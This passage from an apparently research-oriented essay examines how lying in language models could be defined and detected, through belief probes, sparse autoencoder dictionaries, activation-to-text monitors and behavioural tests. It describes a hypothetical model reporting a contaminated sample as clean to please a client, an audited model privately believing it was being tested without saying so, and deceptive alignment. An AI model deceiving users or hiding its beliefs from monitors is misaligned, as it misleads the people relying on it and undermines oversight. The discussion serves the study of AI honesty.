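Role-play can also leave a criterion undefined. If "what the model believes" could mean either the assistant's view or the flat-earther's, a probe that tracks the flat-earther's view can't yet be called mistaken. Von Klinski and colleagues define belief as the assistant's view, which makes the probe mistaken. They do this for safety, since users may be misled either way. The choice is reasonable, but better probes couldn't have removed the need for it. MASK's category of "no belief" mixes the two kinds of failure, because inconsistent answers might come from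 a model without a belief or from questions that failed to elicit one.

### Reading a belief in words

Chalmers's objection that a list of concepts isn't a list of propositions doesn't apply to tools that write sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation vector into a description and the other to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported this with other methods.

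A tool like this might describe the laboratory model's state as "the sample is contaminated, but the client wants good news". That would be the sort of evidence a belief-based criterion needs. But the training explicitly rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful. Another pair of copies might rebuild the vector equally well from "a report about a sample, contamination and an impatient client", which leaves out what the model believes. The ambiguity between the two dictionaries could therefore recur between two descriptions. As with latents, we would have to check which description predicted the model's later behavior.

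Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but that Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is about measurement, and more reliable tools wouldn't by themselves settle which of two equally good descriptions states a belief.

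### Requiring agreement

One repair is to say that a model lied only if every acceptable dictionary contains the belief it contradicted. This prevents anyone from establishing a lie by choosing a convenient dictionary, but it would also make findings of lying very rare. Most latents don't represent propositions, so there will nearly always be an accurate dictionary that lacks a latent for the belief, as there is for the contaminated sample. Counting a belief if any acceptable dictionary contains it would make lying too easy to establish, because someone who searched through enough dictionaries could probably find one that supported the accusation.

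Either version needs a standard for which decompositions are acceptable. If accuracy is the only standard, both of our dictionaries pass. Also requiring that a latent's effects match its content may exclude some dictionaries, but the criterion then relies mostly on the tests of effects.

A related repair would use only features that recur when one retrains an SAE or changes its size. This excludes many features that arise by accident in training, but common features are more likely to recur. "Sample" and "contaminated" occur in many texts, while the proposition that this sample is contaminated may matter in only one conversation. The repair would therefore tend to keep the latents for the two concepts and discard the one for the proposition, so we would again have no verdict. It would work best for beliefs on common topics, but the most important beliefs that a dishonest model conceals could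 be about rare ones.

### Defining belief by its role

A more promising repair identifies a belief by what it does, regardless of which latents it involves. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for a representation of truth. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer, coherent across related propositions, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A direction or subspace found from whole activations could meet these standards, since none of them requires a separate latent for each proposition.

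Existing truth probes do poorly by these standards. A probe that works for one kind of lie but does worse than guessing on another isn't uniform, at least as a measure of the model's default belief. The probe might be flawed, or the model might not have a single representation of truth for every subject. Better training data can help us find out which, as von Klinski and colleagues' probe illustrates.

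The standard of use is awkward to apply to a lie. Suppose we replace the laboratory model's activation with one from a report that found no growth. If the model was lying, it will answer "clean" before the replacement to please the client, and "clean" afterwards because it has no reason to answer otherwise. The belief seems to make no difference to the assertion, so we have to look at other outputs, such as whether the model schedules a repeat test or warns a colleague not to use the sample. If it does these things before the replacement but not after it, we have good evidence that it used the information that the sample was contaminated. This test works without a dictionary, but only in situations where the model can use its belief for something other than the assertion.

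The model might also schedule the repeat test while writing private notes that treat the sample as clean. We could then describe it as having conflicting beliefs, or as having no settled belief. Defining belief by its role may not settle which description is right, because the state plays only part of that role. The criterion is clear when a state plays all of the role or none of it, but may be vague in between.

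Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations that carry information, affect behaviour and support reasoning. But they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have them suggestive but inconclusive. If they are right, we may know what a model represents and still not know whether it can lie.

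An honesty criterion could set a lower standard by using the broader class of attitudes Chalmers suggests, which even a thermostat could have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees. This would avoid the dispute about whether AI systems have minds. But we wouldn't call a thermostat a liar if its display were stuck at 70, even though it would be showing something other than what it represents. The criterion would therefore need a real test of intent, which MASK leaves to the design of its scenarios.

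### Doing without internal states

Finally, we could define honesty by behaviour alone. People outside the company could then evaluate models whose activations they can't see, and the results wouldn't depend on the choice of dictionary. For the contaminated sample, we could go back to the moment before the model answered and continue the conversation several times without the client, asking each time what the report showed. If the model consistently answered that the sample was contaminated, its statement to the client would count as a lie.

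The main drawback is that if a model gave the same false answer in every context we tried, including the neutral ones, MASK would record an inaccurate belief and no lie. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it expects this to serve other goals. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less behaviour from which to infer its beliefs.

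We could go further and adopt a standard of truthfulness like the one in *Truthful AI*. Under that standard, a model that reports a contaminated sample as clean has failed whether it lied or misread the laboratory report, and nobody has to find out which. This is enough for a client who needs to know whether the sample is safe, but a developer also has to know why the model failed in order to decide whether to improve its reading of laboratory reports or to stop it from misleading clients.
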